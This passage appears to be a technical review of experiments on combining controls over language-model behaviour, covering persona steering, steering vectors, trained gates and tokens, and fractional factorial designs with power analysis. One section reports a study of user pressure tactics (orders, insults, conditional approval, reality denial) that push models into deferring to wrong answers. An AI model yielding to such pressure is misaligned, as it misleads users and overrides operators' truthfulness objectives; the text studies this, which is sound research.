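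### Personas with unexpected views

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) called a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data, as with a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Such people are common. In one survey, 44.5% of Americans who identified as liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

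The study paired 60 stances on politics, race and gender with demographic groups, and asked seven models to write statements from each persona's point of view. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the requested stance. The table gives the average percentage that did:

| Topic | Stance alone | Stance with a matching group | Stance with a mismatched group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
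| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The gap between matching and mismatched groups averaged 9.7 percentage points. Every stance appeared with both groups, such as liberals and conservatives, so the gap measures an interaction between group and stance. If half the stances are typical of each group, the gap equals half the difference of differences, which would be about 33 points for politics. Adding a matching group made almost no difference compared with the stance alone, so mismatched groups caused almost all of the gap. Some models expressed the stereotypical view even though the prompt stated the opposite one.

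This score covers only the stance, so a model that ignored the demographic group would lose no points despite meeting only half of the request. The models are also long out of date. GPT-3.5, the best of them, already had gaps of about 1 point or less on race and gender, though its gap on politics was still 16.5 points.

In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (November 2026), Chu, Pong and colleagues gave three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the backstories of survey respondents and asked the models to predict each person's answers. Their method learns a representation of the persona and refines it over several turns of simulated dialogue. Average accuracy was 27% to 29% with an ordinary prompt and 38% to 41% with the refinement, so the models still got most answers wrong.

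Those averages pool congruous and incongruous personas, so they don't show whether unusual combinations gained more. On politics, all three models scored exactly 13.8% before refinement, which suggests that they were giving the same default answers regardless of the persona. Some of the improvement may come from abandoning those defaults. Chu and colleagues compare the two kinds of persona on the variety of wording in longer answers, but the difference was less than one percentage point even without refinement. Varied wording is also weak evidence that the answers match the persona's views. The 2024 gap may have narrowed in current models, but this study can't show whether it has.

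### System objectives and user pressure

An operator may tell a model to be truthful, only for a user to pressure it into agreeing with something false. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, tested this with a full factorial design. One factor was the objective in the system prompt, which put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The other four were kinds of pressure that the user's message could include:

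- Directive control: an order to obey without arguing
- Personal derogation: a warning that failure to give the wanted answer will prove the model less capable than people say
- Conditional approval: a promise to trust the model more if it complies
- Reality denial: a demand to treat the user's description of reality as correct

The design has 32 cells. Six models answered multiple-choice questions drawn from a pool of about 30,000. An and colleagues measured how often the models chose the correct answer and how often they accepted a wrong answer when the user suggested one. They call the second measure deference.

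A design with five two-level factors can estimate 31 effects. The fitted model included only the five main effects and the four interactions between the objective and each kind of pressure. It left out the six interactions between pairs of pressures and every interaction among three or more factors. The study therefore didn't test whether insults and orders reinforce each other, although the data from the 32 cells could be used to test this.

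An and colleagues worked in log-odds, so an additive result means that a kind of pressure multiplies the odds by the same factor under both objectives. Each figure in the table is the factor, calculated from their coefficients, by which reality denial multiplied the odds that a model would accept the wrong answer.

| Model | Objective: accuracy | Objective: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 3.8 |
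| GPT-5 | 184 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.1 | 0.5 |

The effects were close to additive in Qwen3-32B and the two smaller open models in its family. In GPT-5 the interaction was not statistically significant, even though the two figures differed greatly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max had crossover interactions: reality denial made them more likely to accept the wrong answer when the system prompt put accuracy first, and less likely when it put satisfaction first. Both interactions were highly significant. An and colleagues suggest that some models have built-in moderation that resists manipulative prompts, but they don't test whether the drop under the satisfaction objective was itself different from zero.

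In the open models, the effects of the system prompt and the user's pressure on factual accuracy were not additive. In Qwen3-14B, reality denial multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.73 under the accuracy objective but by 0.20 under the satisfaction objective. Someone who measured only deference would have concluded that the two acted independently in this model.

### How adjectives change each other's effects

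Single words can also act as settings. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) added combinations drawn from a list of 100 adjectives, such as "bold" and "academic", to prompts for five models and measured their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, he sampled 200 for each question and estimated each adjective's Shapley value, a weighted average of the change in accuracy from adding the adjective to every possible set of the others.

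Malmqvist measures an interaction by comparing an adjective's Shapley value when a second adjective is always present with its ordinary Shapley value. Suppose there are only two adjectives, and the first adds 4 points to accuracy by itself but only 1 point when the second is present. Its ordinary Shapley value is the average, 2.5, and its conditional value is 1. The measured interaction is therefore −1.5, half the difference of differences (1 − 4 = −3). With more adjectives, the measure averages over all the others, so it can hide an interaction that changes sign when a third adjective is present.

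For the interaction study, Malmqvist narrowed the list to five adjectives per model. For each question, he fixed each adjective in turn and sampled 100 combinations, which took 142,500 calls per model. But five adjectives have only 32 combinations, so a full factorial experiment on the same 285 questions would have needed 9,120 calls to get one answer to each question under each combination. It would also have let him estimate every interaction.

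The paper's abstract reports that adjectives in gpt-4o-mini could strengthen, weaken or reverse each other's effects. The results section supports this with correlations between the adjectives' effects across questions, not with the conditional values. In o3, for example, "academic" tended to help on questions where "active" and "plain" hurt. That pattern could occur even if the words' effects added up on every question.

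There is better evidence that an adjective's effect depends on the rest of the prompt. Asking for an expert with the quality the adjective names, instead of asking for the quality directly, reversed the effect in at least nine of 25 cases. Many of these effects were under one percentage point, so some of the reversals could be noise.

### Adding steering vectors

The simplest way to combine steering vectors is to add them to the same activations. If *u* and *v* are directions of length one, this replaces *h* with *h* + α*u* + β*v*. The component of *h* along *u* changes by α + β(*u*·*v*), where *u*·*v* measures how much the two directions overlap and is zero if they are at right angles and one if they are identical.

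*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.87 between the directions for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems in Llama 2 7B Chat. Adding one unit of the first and subtracting one unit of the second moves the activations only 0.13 units along the first direction, so the two settings nearly cancel out along it. Adding one unit of each moves the activations 1.87 units along that direction, which can overshoot the range in which steering works.

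They also tried to make the model warmer and less sycophantic, as someone might want from a therapy chatbot. The score is the percentage of test questions on which the model preferred the answer that showed the trait:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
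| Both, with their correction | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The first four rows form a two-by-two design. Steering against sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points, while steering towards warmth raised it by only 4.5. The additive prediction for warmth is 26.5 + 66.0 − 61.5 = 31.0%, and the actual figure was 30.0%. The combination's low warmth came from the spillover of steering against sycophancy, not from an interaction between the two settings. The settings did interact on sycophancy, where the actual figure was 6 points above the additive prediction of 45.5%. The combination therefore reduced sycophancy somewhat less than expected.

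### Separating overlapping directions

Ogasawara and colleagues' correction has two parts. The first sets each trait to a target level, as *Constitutional Value Potentials* does, instead of adding a fixed amount. If the directions overlap, setting the second trait disturbs the first, so the result depends on the order in which they are set. The second part, which they call orthogonalising, removes this problem by describing each activation as an amount of *u*, an amount of *v* and a remainder. The method can then set either amount without changing the other.

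This makes the traits independent in the new coordinates, but the later layers of the model may still mix them. The corrected steering raised warmth from 30% to 43%, well below the 61.5% the model scored without steering. Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that the training examples were partly responsible, since very few were both warm and free of sycophancy.

The correction did better on five pairs of strongly overlapping traits, such as seeking power and seeking wealth. The researchers measured how much one trait's score depended on the other's setting by calculating the score's standard deviation as that setting changed. It fell from 1.51 with plain addition to 0.83 with the correction. This measure can't separate spillover from interaction, because either would make the score vary.

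They also report how far each trait's score could move when the other trait was set low and when it was set high. If scores rise steadily with the setting, the difference between these two ranges roughly estimates the interaction. With plain addition, the ranges averaged 1.7 and differed by 0.9, so the effect of one setting depended heavily on the other. With the correction, they averaged 3.4 and differed by 0.4, so the interaction fell from about half the size of the effect to about an eighth.

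Most of the wider range came from setting traits to target levels, which gave average ranges of 3.2 and 3.0 even without orthogonalising. Orthogonalising mainly made the order in which the traits were set irrelevant. Without it, the trait set last was hardly affected by the other (standard deviation 0.36), while the trait set first was affected more (0.98). A developer who cares much more about one trait may get better results by setting that trait last than by treating both equally.

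A further test steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness and away from toxicity and bias. The corrected method beat the unsteered model on all three datasets, by 6 to 15.5 points, but setting the levels without orthogonalising did slightly better. The comparison doesn't include steering each trait alone, so it doesn't show whether the traits interacted.

### Learned gates

Directions can interfere even if they barely overlap. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* tested 126 combinations of a language and a behaviour in nine open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The nine languages included Arabic and Japanese, and the behaviours included formality, humour and truthfulness. The directions had little overlap, but simply adding them together averaged only 49.6 out of 100. This method scored 70.6 when the target language was English and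 26.5 when it was Arabic.

The study's explanation is that a fixed strength can't respond to what the other vectors have already done. Each vector acts at every layer, so by the later layers the activations no longer look like those for which the experimenter chose the strength. The proposed remedy is a gate, which is a small formula that calculates the strength from the current activations:

α = *w*·*h* + *b*

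Training adjusts *w* and *b* for each trait and layer, while the steering vectors and the model's own weights stay fixed. The results for different ways of combining a language with a behaviour were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain addition | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first held fixed | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

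Training the gates together made them coordinate. In one model, jointly trained gates were more strongly active at the same time than separately trained gates, and they more often had opposite signs. Steering with jointly trained gates also did less damage to general knowledge than plain addition. On a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with jointly trained gates and 41.6% with plain addition.

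The scores can't show how much the settings interact, because each score is a harmonic mean of measures such as whether the reply is in the right language, shows the behaviour and answers the question. A low value on any measure pulls the whole score down.

The comparison with prompting may also make the gates look better than they are, because the behaviours included toxicity, bias and compliance with harmful requests, which many models refuse to show when a prompt asks for them. More importantly, the best method trained a new set of gates for each combination, using examples that showed all the wanted traits. That may be practical for an operator with one product, but it soon becomes impractical as the number of values grows. Success on the trained combinations also would not show that the model could handle a new one.

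### Trained composition tokens

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model how to combine settings in general. A token is a unit of text that the model reads as a list of numbers. The researchers trained an artificial token for each behaviour, so that adding it to a prompt had the same effect as a written instruction. They then froze these tokens and trained another, meaning roughly "and", on pairs of behaviours. They left the model's weights unchanged throughout.

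The 15 behaviours, all checkable by a program, were five languages, four word-count ranges, three capitalisation styles and several limits on the number of sentences. Four of these behaviours, including German and a length of 70 to 90 words, were not used to train the "and" token. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every behaviour in a combination that included at least one of these four.

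| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition of steering vectors | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Behaviour tokens without "and" | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Behaviour tokens with trained "and" | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Trained tokens and written instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The trained "and" token clearly helped, even with three behaviours, although it was trained only on pairs. Its success rate was higher, at 90.9%, on pairs made entirely from the 11 behaviours that were not held out. The four held-out behaviours were probably harder, and this explains the difference better than unfamiliar combinations do, since written instructions involved no such training and had a similar drop, from 90.7% to 71.8%.

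The tokens did not always outperform written instructions. On Llama and Gemma models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, they did slightly worse than instructions, and using both together worked best. The tokens were also more sensitive to order. With three behaviours in Qwen3-8B, the best and worst orders differed on average by more than 20 percentage points for tokens, compared with 15 to 18 points for instructions.

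These figures are joint success rates, so some decline from pairs to triples is expected. If every behaviour had the same success rate and failures were independent, a rate of 76.9% for pairs would imply about 67% for triples. The actual rate for triples was lower, at 59.5%, but the triples also contained a different mix of behaviours, so the shortfall doesn't prove that the behaviours interfered with each other.

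### Prompts and vectors compared

Both studies that tested the two routes found that prompting beat plain addition of steering vectors, but their results differ on how badly plain addition fails. It averaged 49.6 out of 100 in the experiment on gates and succeeded on 0.5% of pairs in the experiment on tokens. The test in the experiment on tokens was stricter, since a reply of 91 words fails a limit of 90, while the experiment on gates gave partial credit for formality or humour. The strength of the vectors may also have mattered, as plain addition produced broken text in the experiment on tokens, with an average quality of 1.1 out of 5. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* describes an earlier multilingual study in which plain addition could succeed with well-chosen layers and strengths but was unreliable across settings.

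The evidence also conflicts on why vectors interfere. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute the interference to overlapping directions, and their correction helped most where the overlap was large. But severe failures occurred despite little overlap in the experiment on gates, and a method that rotates activations within a space shared by all the traits scored 48.2, no better than plain addition. Overlap is probably one of several causes, so developers have reason to test two steering vectors together even when they are almost at right angles.

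With training, either vectors or tokens can work about as well as prompts, at least for simple traits, but there is much less evidence for values. When Kim and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B towards one of Schwartz's values at a time, steering vectors gave only limited control, while prompts worked moderately well. *Constitutional Value Potentials* shifted the balance between competing values, but it used a single direction for each pair, so it never set two values independently.

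The experiments also used different models. Those with prompts included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025 but are no longer the best available. The experiments that combined vectors or tokens used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, partly because these methods need access to a model's internals. Larger models may behave differently. In the token experiment, success with three behaviours rose from 59.5% with an 8-billion-parameter model to 68.0% with a 14-billion-parameter model, and written instructions improved by a similar amount.

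The choice of traits is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to values. Replying in German and staying under 90 words barely conflict, and a program can check both. High candour and high kindness may require different content, and their scores depend on a judge. A method that combines language and length perfectly could still fail to combine candour and kindness, for example in feedback on a bad poem.

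## Fractional designs that test only some combinations

Ten value settings produce 1,024 combinations if each has two levels and 1,048,576 if each has four. An experimenter who can't test them all can use a fractional factorial design, which tests a balanced subset. This design can measure every main effect with a small share of the combinations, but it makes some effects impossible to tell apart, a problem statisticians call aliasing. In an experiment on values, a conflict between two settings can then look like the effect of a third.

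### Half of the candour experiment

The full experiment on candour (A), kindness (B) and respect for tradition (C) had eight cells. Suppose the developer can afford only four, and keeps those in which the three signs multiply to plus:

| Candour (A) | Kindness (B) | Tradition (C) | AB | Candour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | − | − | 82 |
| − | + | − | − | 32 |
| − | − | + | + | 22 |
| + | + | + | + | 52 |

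Each setting is high in two cells and low in two, and every pair of settings appears in all four combinations. Even so, the coefficient for tradition (C) comes out as (−82 − 32 + 22 + 52) / 4 = −10, while the full experiment gave −2. The columns for C and AB are identical in these four cells, so the calculation gives the sum of their coefficients, −2 + (−8) = −10.

A coefficient of −10 means that raising tradition seems to lower the candour score by 20 points. Raising tradition actually lowers it by 4 points on average, and the other 16 come from the interaction between candour and kindness. A developer who trusted the estimate would try to fix the tradition setting and miss the conflict between candour and kindness. The estimates for candour (20) and kindness (−5) are correct only because their aliases, BC and AC, happen to be zero. Collecting more responses in the same four cells would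 make the −10 estimate more precise, but it would not separate the effect of tradition from the interaction.

The other four cells score 32, 62, 84 and 34. In this half, the columns for C and AB have opposite signs, so the estimate for tradition is C − AB = −2 + 8 = 6. Tradition therefore appears to lower candour by 20 points in one half of the experiment and raise it by 12 in the other. The developer can recover the true coefficients by combining the halves. The average of −10 and 6 is −2, which is C, and half the difference between them is −8, which is AB.

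This works only if nothing else changes between the two halves. Their average scores are 47 and 53, and half the difference is the three-way interaction, −3. If the provider updated the judge between the two halves and scores rose by 6 points, the developer would see the same difference even with no interaction. Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026) prove in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* that when a design confounds the treatments with outside influences in this way, no later analysis can separate them.

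### Generators and resolution

Statisticians pick the cells of a fraction with rules called generators. The table above uses the generator C = AB, which means it lists all four combinations of A and B and sets C to the product of their signs. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of pluses, written I, so multiplying both sides by C gives I = ABC. This equation is the defining relation, and it determines every alias. Multiplying an effect by ABC and canceling any letter that appears twice gives its alias, so the alias of A is BC.

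Smaller fractions need more generators. For example, five settings can be tested in eight cells with the generators D = AB and E = AC, which give the defining relation I = ABD = ACE = BCDE. Each effect then has three aliases, which for A are BD, CE and ABCDE.

A design's resolution is the number of letters in the shortest product in its defining relation, written as a Roman numeral. The last column of this table gives the size of the smallest standard fraction for ten two-level settings.

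| Resolution | Example | Lowest-order aliases of a main effect | Lowest-order aliases of a two-way interaction | Cells for ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | I = ABC | Two-way interactions | Main effects | 16 |
| IV | I = ABCD | Three-way interactions | Other two-way interactions | 32 |
| V | I = ABCDE | Four-way interactions | Three-way interactions | 128 |

Resolution III is a poor choice for testing combinations of values, since a conflict between two settings can look like the effect of a third. A resolution IV design can show that some pair interacts, but often not which one. In the example I = ABCD, a conflict between candour and kindness gives the same result as a conflict between C and D. Resolution V separates the interactions of all the pairs if interactions among three or more settings are small.

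The number of cells a design needs grows quickly as settings gain more levels. Ten settings with four levels each have 30 independent main-effect terms and 405 two-way interaction terms, so any design that estimates them all, plus a constant, needs at least 436 cells.

### A half-fraction of training choices

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a half-fraction to test five published improvements to small language models. These were choices about architecture and training rather than values, but they show what a fraction can do when each cell is expensive, because each one required training a new model from scratch. The improvements were:

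- G, a gate on the output of the attention layers
- M, a training algorithm called Muon
- S, extra normalisation
- E, mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks
- H, a hybrid that replaces six of the eight attention layers with a type called Gated DeltaNet

The design used the defining relation I = GMSEH, which gives it resolution V. It includes 16 of the 32 configurations, of which five have one improvement, ten have three, and one has all five. Sengupta trained each configuration twice with different random seeds and measured its loss, the error in predicting unseen text, where lower is better.

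| Improvement | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|
| E | −0.098 |
| M | −0.051 |
| H | −0.037 |
| S | −0.019 |
| G | +0.002 |

Sengupta concluded that the gains mostly combine, and the model with all five improvements had the lowest loss of the 16. The largest two-way interaction, between M and H, was +0.012, which on this scale means that using one reduces the benefit of the other by 0.024, more than the average benefit of S. The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when added to the unmodified model, so someone testing one change at a time would have kept it, but averaged over the fraction it had no useful effect.

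The unmodified model was not one of the 16 cells, so it can be used to check the design's assumptions. The main effects and two-way interactions estimated from the same seed predict that adding the gate to the unmodified model would raise the loss by about 0.001, but it lowered the loss by 0.019. Run-to-run variation would typically produce an error of about 0.005 in this comparison, so the gap of 0.02 is probably not noise. The likely explanation is that the 16 higher-order interactions the design assumes are negligible added up to a noticeable error, even though each could be tiny.

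Sixteen cells determine 16 coefficients exactly, which leaves no data for estimating noise unless runs are repeated. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and treats the spread among them as noise. It overestimated the noise about sixfold, and only E, M and H stood out. The repeated runs showed that ten of the 15 effects were larger than noise would explain. Repeating runs can't remove aliasing, so the estimated interaction between G and M still includes the three-way interaction of S, E and H.

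### The assumptions behind a fraction

Lenth's method relies on effect sparsity, the principle that a few effects account for most of the variation. Fractional designs usually also rely on effect hierarchy and effect heredity. Effect hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-way interactions, which tend to be larger than three-way ones. Effect heredity means that an interaction is more likely when its factors have effects of their own.

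*Principles and Guidelines for Experimental Design*, from the documentation for the statistics program JMP, recommends at least twice as many runs as there are effects likely to be significant. Sengupta's ten active effects would have called for at least 20 cells under this rule, but no one knew about those effects in advance.

Analysts also use these principles to choose between aliases, as *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote* (2024) does with software. In the half-fraction of the candour experiment, they could easily choose the wrong one. Under hierarchy, they would choose tradition's main effect over the interaction between candour and kindness, even though the interaction was four times as large. Under heredity, the interaction is plausible because candour has a big effect, but tradition's main effect isn't ruled out.

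*A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (2017) instead uses the effect of one factor at a single level of another. Suppose that A is candour, B is kindness, and AB is aliased with CD. The coefficient for candour is 10, and the shared coefficient for AB and CD is −9. If the interaction is AB, candour has a coefficient of 19 when kindness is low and 1 when it is high. Both estimates could then be explained by candour having a large effect only when kindness is low. This is simpler than a candour effect plus an unrelated interaction between C and D, so it is a good reason to suspect AB, though only testing more cells could confirm it.

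Much of the evidence for these principles comes from engineering. In *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, Li (2006) measured all three across 113 data sets from published factorial experiments and argued that such regularities are critical to planning experiments efficiently. Li also found that most of the active two-way interactions were synergistic, meaning that when engineers set each factor to raise the outcome, the interactions usually raised it further.

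That finding is of little help to someone who wants several values at once. The interaction between candour and kindness is synergistic in Li's sense because it adds 8 points to the candour score when candour is high and kindness is low, the best levels for that score. If a client wants both settings high, the same interaction subtracts 8 points from the candour score.

Evidence from language models is mixed. In the compound prompt study by Jadhav and colleagues, three-way interactions averaged close to zero, as the hierarchy principle predicts, but one two-way interaction was strong enough to reverse a factor's effect.

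### Why conflicting values are a hard case

The hierarchy assumption, that main effects tend to be larger than interactions, is least safe when values conflict. In the earlier example, where kindness dominated on a conflict prompt, the interaction was as large as the main effect of candour. It was that large because one value overrode the other, so an experimenter should expect similar interactions on other conflict prompts.

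With three values, overriding can make every effect the same size. Suppose a model gives a candid answer only when candour is high and both kindness and tradition are low. It scores 90 for that combination and 10 for the other seven. The three main effects and all four interactions then have coefficients of +10 or −10. The half-fraction that includes the candid combination gives main-effect coefficients of size 20, twice their true size. In the other half, every score is 10, so the settings appear to have no effect.

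The same thing happens on a larger scale whenever a model fails in just one combination. The failure contributes equally to every coefficient, from the main effects to the highest-order interaction, so it completely violates the hierarchy principle. A fraction that omits that combination can't reveal the failure. Fractions are therefore much better for testing the claim about the average than the claim about every combination.

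Instruction order can also distort the results. Suppose a model always follows the later of two conflicting instructions, and the experimenter adds order as a third factor in a four-cell half-fraction. Only one cell has both candour and kindness set high, so the experiment tests the conflict in only one order. If the candour instruction comes last in that cell, candour will seem to dominate, whereas kindness will seem to dominate in the other half-fraction because the order is reversed.

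Sparsity may be a safer assumption, since most pairs of values might not conflict. The study that used Schwartz's circle to choose conflicting values selected only 12 of the 45 possible pairs. If conflicts are few but large, the experimenter can choose generators that alias each suspected conflict with an interaction nobody expects. A resolution V design is still safer for prompts where values conflict, but resolution IV may be enough where they are compatible.

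### Covering more cells with the same budget

Fractional designs save the most money when each new cell has a high fixed cost, as when the experimenter has to train a model for it. Steering by prompt has almost no such cost, because a new cell only needs a different system prompt. An experimenter who plans to collect 12,800 responses could collect 100 in each of 128 cells, or 12 or 13 in each of 1,024. Every response contributes to every main effect and two-way interaction in both designs, so the estimates are about equally precise, but using all 1,024 cells removes the aliasing.

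One way to do this is to split the 1,024 cells into eight resolution V fractions of 128 cells and give different fractions to different prompts. Each prompt still provides a balanced set of comparisons, and the prompts together cover every cell. Differences between prompts then cannot be separated from seven interactions, but each of these can involve five or more settings, so few experimenters would want to estimate them.

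Researchers can also draw the settings at random for each response. Shyamal and colleagues prove that setting each factor high with probability one half, independently of the others, is close to the best choice for estimating interactions of any order. Suppose instead that kindness (factor B) is high in 80% of responses. The columns for A and AB then agree 80% of the time, so their effects are hard to separate. With a probability of one half, the columns agree only about half the time, and the analyst can separate the effects.

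A random sample has small correlations between many columns, whereas a planned fraction has perfect correlations between some columns and none between others. The small correlations are usually less of a problem because they shrink as the sample grows. However, the theorem's bound on the required sample size is too loose to use for planning. For two-way interactions, the bound grows with roughly the sixth power of the number of settings, while the number of coefficients grows only with the square.

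Random sampling also gives every combination some chance of selection, which Egami and Imai require for estimating AMIEs and other averages over combinations. A single fixed fraction gives some combinations no chance, so its averages describe those combinations only if the assumptions about absent interactions are correct. If researchers would rather avoid some combinations, the standard advice is to give those a small chance of selection instead of none. Alternatively, they can restrict the analysis and conclusions to a subset in which every combination has some chance of selection.

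### When only some combinations are allowed

Some clients will want to emphasise only a few values at a time. Choosing exactly three of ten values gives 120 possible combinations. Ordinary factorial designs don't suit this case because most of their combinations set the wrong number of values high. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) develops designs for experiments in which every run must have the same number of active factors. One motivating case is a prompt with room for only a few of the available components.

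A good design of this kind uses all factors equally often, and all pairs of factors equally often. If *n* cells each activate *k* of *p* factors, each factor should appear in *nk*/*p* cells and each pair in *nk*(*k* − 1) / (*p*(*p* − 1)). With 30 cells and three of ten values in each, every value appears nine times and every pair twice. When these numbers aren't whole, Xie and colleagues search for the most balanced design possible by swapping factors in and out of cells.

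Because the restriction always keeps three values high, raising one means lowering another, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a single value. The priority weights discussed earlier have the same limitation. Xie and colleagues used simulated data with only main effects to test how well their designs identify active factors, so those tests don't show how well the designs detect conflicts between values.

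If the excluded combinations follow no simple pattern, the experimenter can use a D-optimal design. The experimenter first lists the coefficients to estimate and the allowed combinations. Each possible design has a matrix **X** with a row for each chosen combination and a column for each coefficient. The D-optimal design has the largest determinant of **X**ᵀ**X**, which makes the joint uncertainty about the coefficients as small as possible. A computer usually finds a good design by starting with a random set of allowed combinations and swapping them one at a time for others until no swap increases the determinant.

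The resulting design is optimal only for the listed coefficients. Unlisted effects can still distort the estimates of those coefficients through partial aliasing. If the columns for a three-way and a two-way interaction have a correlation of 0.3, roughly 30% of the three-way effect may be added to the two-way estimate.

### An unfinished design

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, used a D-optimal design to study systems that look up documents before a language model answers a question. They varied eight parts of the system, with two to five options each, which gave 30,720 combinations. Testing them all would have cost about $600,000 in model fees alone. Their design needed only 242 runs, ten more than the number of coefficients to estimate, which was 232: a constant, 22 main-effect terms and 209 two-way terms.

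They completed 167 runs. Twelve others failed, and they dropped 63 that used GraphRAG, a method of organising documents, after a small test found that it doubled response times without improving retrieval. Dropping them removed only 20 coefficients. Even without the twelve failures, the remaining 179 runs would have been too few to fit the full model's 212 coefficients. They also based the decision on retrieval scores, although the main planned test of interactions concerned faithfulness, meaning whether the retrieved documents support the answer.

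Levy and colleagues planned to test whether the two-way interactions together explained at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness. They had faithfulness scores for 122 configurations but could later recover the detailed data for only 113. They tried two substitutes for the planned analysis and judged the hypothesis unconfirmed. Interactions explained 4% of the variation in the analysis of individual answers and 43% in the analysis of averages.

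Results for a single pair of factors also depended on the analysis. One analysis found an interaction between the method of rewriting questions and the method of checking answers, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Another analysis, which used fewer configurations and accounted for their sharing the same questions, gave a p-value of 0.37. The large, unfinished experiment therefore could not establish whether the two factors interacted. Levy and colleagues then ran a small full factorial experiment that tested all 20 combinations of them. The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but explained only about 3% of the variation.

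The paper's most striking result about combinations came from a simpler comparison, in which a system that used three techniques improved retrieval by only 17%, although their individual gains added up to 47%. That system also differed from the baseline in other ways, so interactions among the three techniques may not explain the whole shortfall.

An experimenter who might have to stop early can run a large design as a series of smaller balanced fractions. If the money runs out, the completed fractions still form a usable experiment, though with more aliasing than planned. Deciding which options to drop before generating the design also helps, because the computer can then choose the best cells for the remaining options.

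## Sample size and statistical power

The more data an experiment collects, the smaller the effects it can detect. Power is the chance that an experiment gives a statistically significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. An experiment that reaches 80% power for main effects can still have very little power for interactions, as Neyman complained in 1935.

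### The factor of 16

The statistician Andrew Gelman put a number on the problem in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Suppose an experiment collects *N* responses, split equally between the four cells of a two-by-two design, and scores within each cell have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of candour is the average of one half of the responses minus the average of the other half. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

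√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

The difference of differences combines four averages, each from *N*/4 responses, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect, which makes it four times smaller relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction with the same power as the main effect takes 4² = 16 times as much data.

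At the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of 2.8 standard errors gives 80% power. In an experiment with that much power for the main effect, Gelman's interaction is only 0.7 standard errors from zero and has 10% power. Even a significant estimate would be misleading, because it would have to be a large overestimate, on average more than three times the true interaction.

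In a follow-up post, Gelman shows how much the answer depends on the assumed effect size. The table applies his three cases to candour and kindness and adds the coefficients under −1/+1 coding.

| Effect of candour, kindness low | Effect of candour, kindness high | Main effect | Difference of differences | Coefficients (A, AB) | Data needed for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | −10 | 10, −2.5 | 16 times as much |
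| 30 | 10 | 20 | −20 | 10, −5 | 4 times as much |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | −40 | 10, −10 | The same |

The last row is the earlier example of a conflict prompt where kindness dominates. When one value completely overrides another, the interaction is as easy to detect as the main effect.

*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, argues that interactions are no harder to detect than main effects in balanced experiments. With −1/+1 coding, every coefficient has the same standard error, σ/√*N*, so tests of equal-sized coefficients have equal power. In the tutorial's simulations of a two-by-two experiment with 40 participants, power was about 35% for the interaction and both main effects.

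The two arguments are compatible. The last row of the table shows the case of equal coefficients, where Gelman also says that the same amount of data is enough. His interaction is half the size of the main effect by his convention, but its coefficient is only a quarter as large. The choice of coding doesn't change the power to detect a given pattern of scores. The disagreement is partly about which convention defines "equal size" and partly about how large interactions tend to be.

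Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2019), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, reanalysed 15 published field experiments in economics and found that the median interaction was 0.37 times the size of the main effect. They measured main effects against the cell with no treatments, which uses only half the data, so detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect takes 8 times the sample needed for the main effect, rather than 16 times. An interaction 0.37 times the size takes about 15 times the sample. Chance errors inflate the apparent size of small interactions, so the true ratio of interaction to main effect may be lower than 0.37.

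Field experiments on schools and charities are a weak guide to language models. In the compound prompt study, the interaction between format and urgency in GPT-4o-mini was larger than either main effect. An experimenter should decide on the smallest interaction that would matter to a client and choose a sample large enough to detect it, rather than rely on a typical ratio of interactions to main effects.

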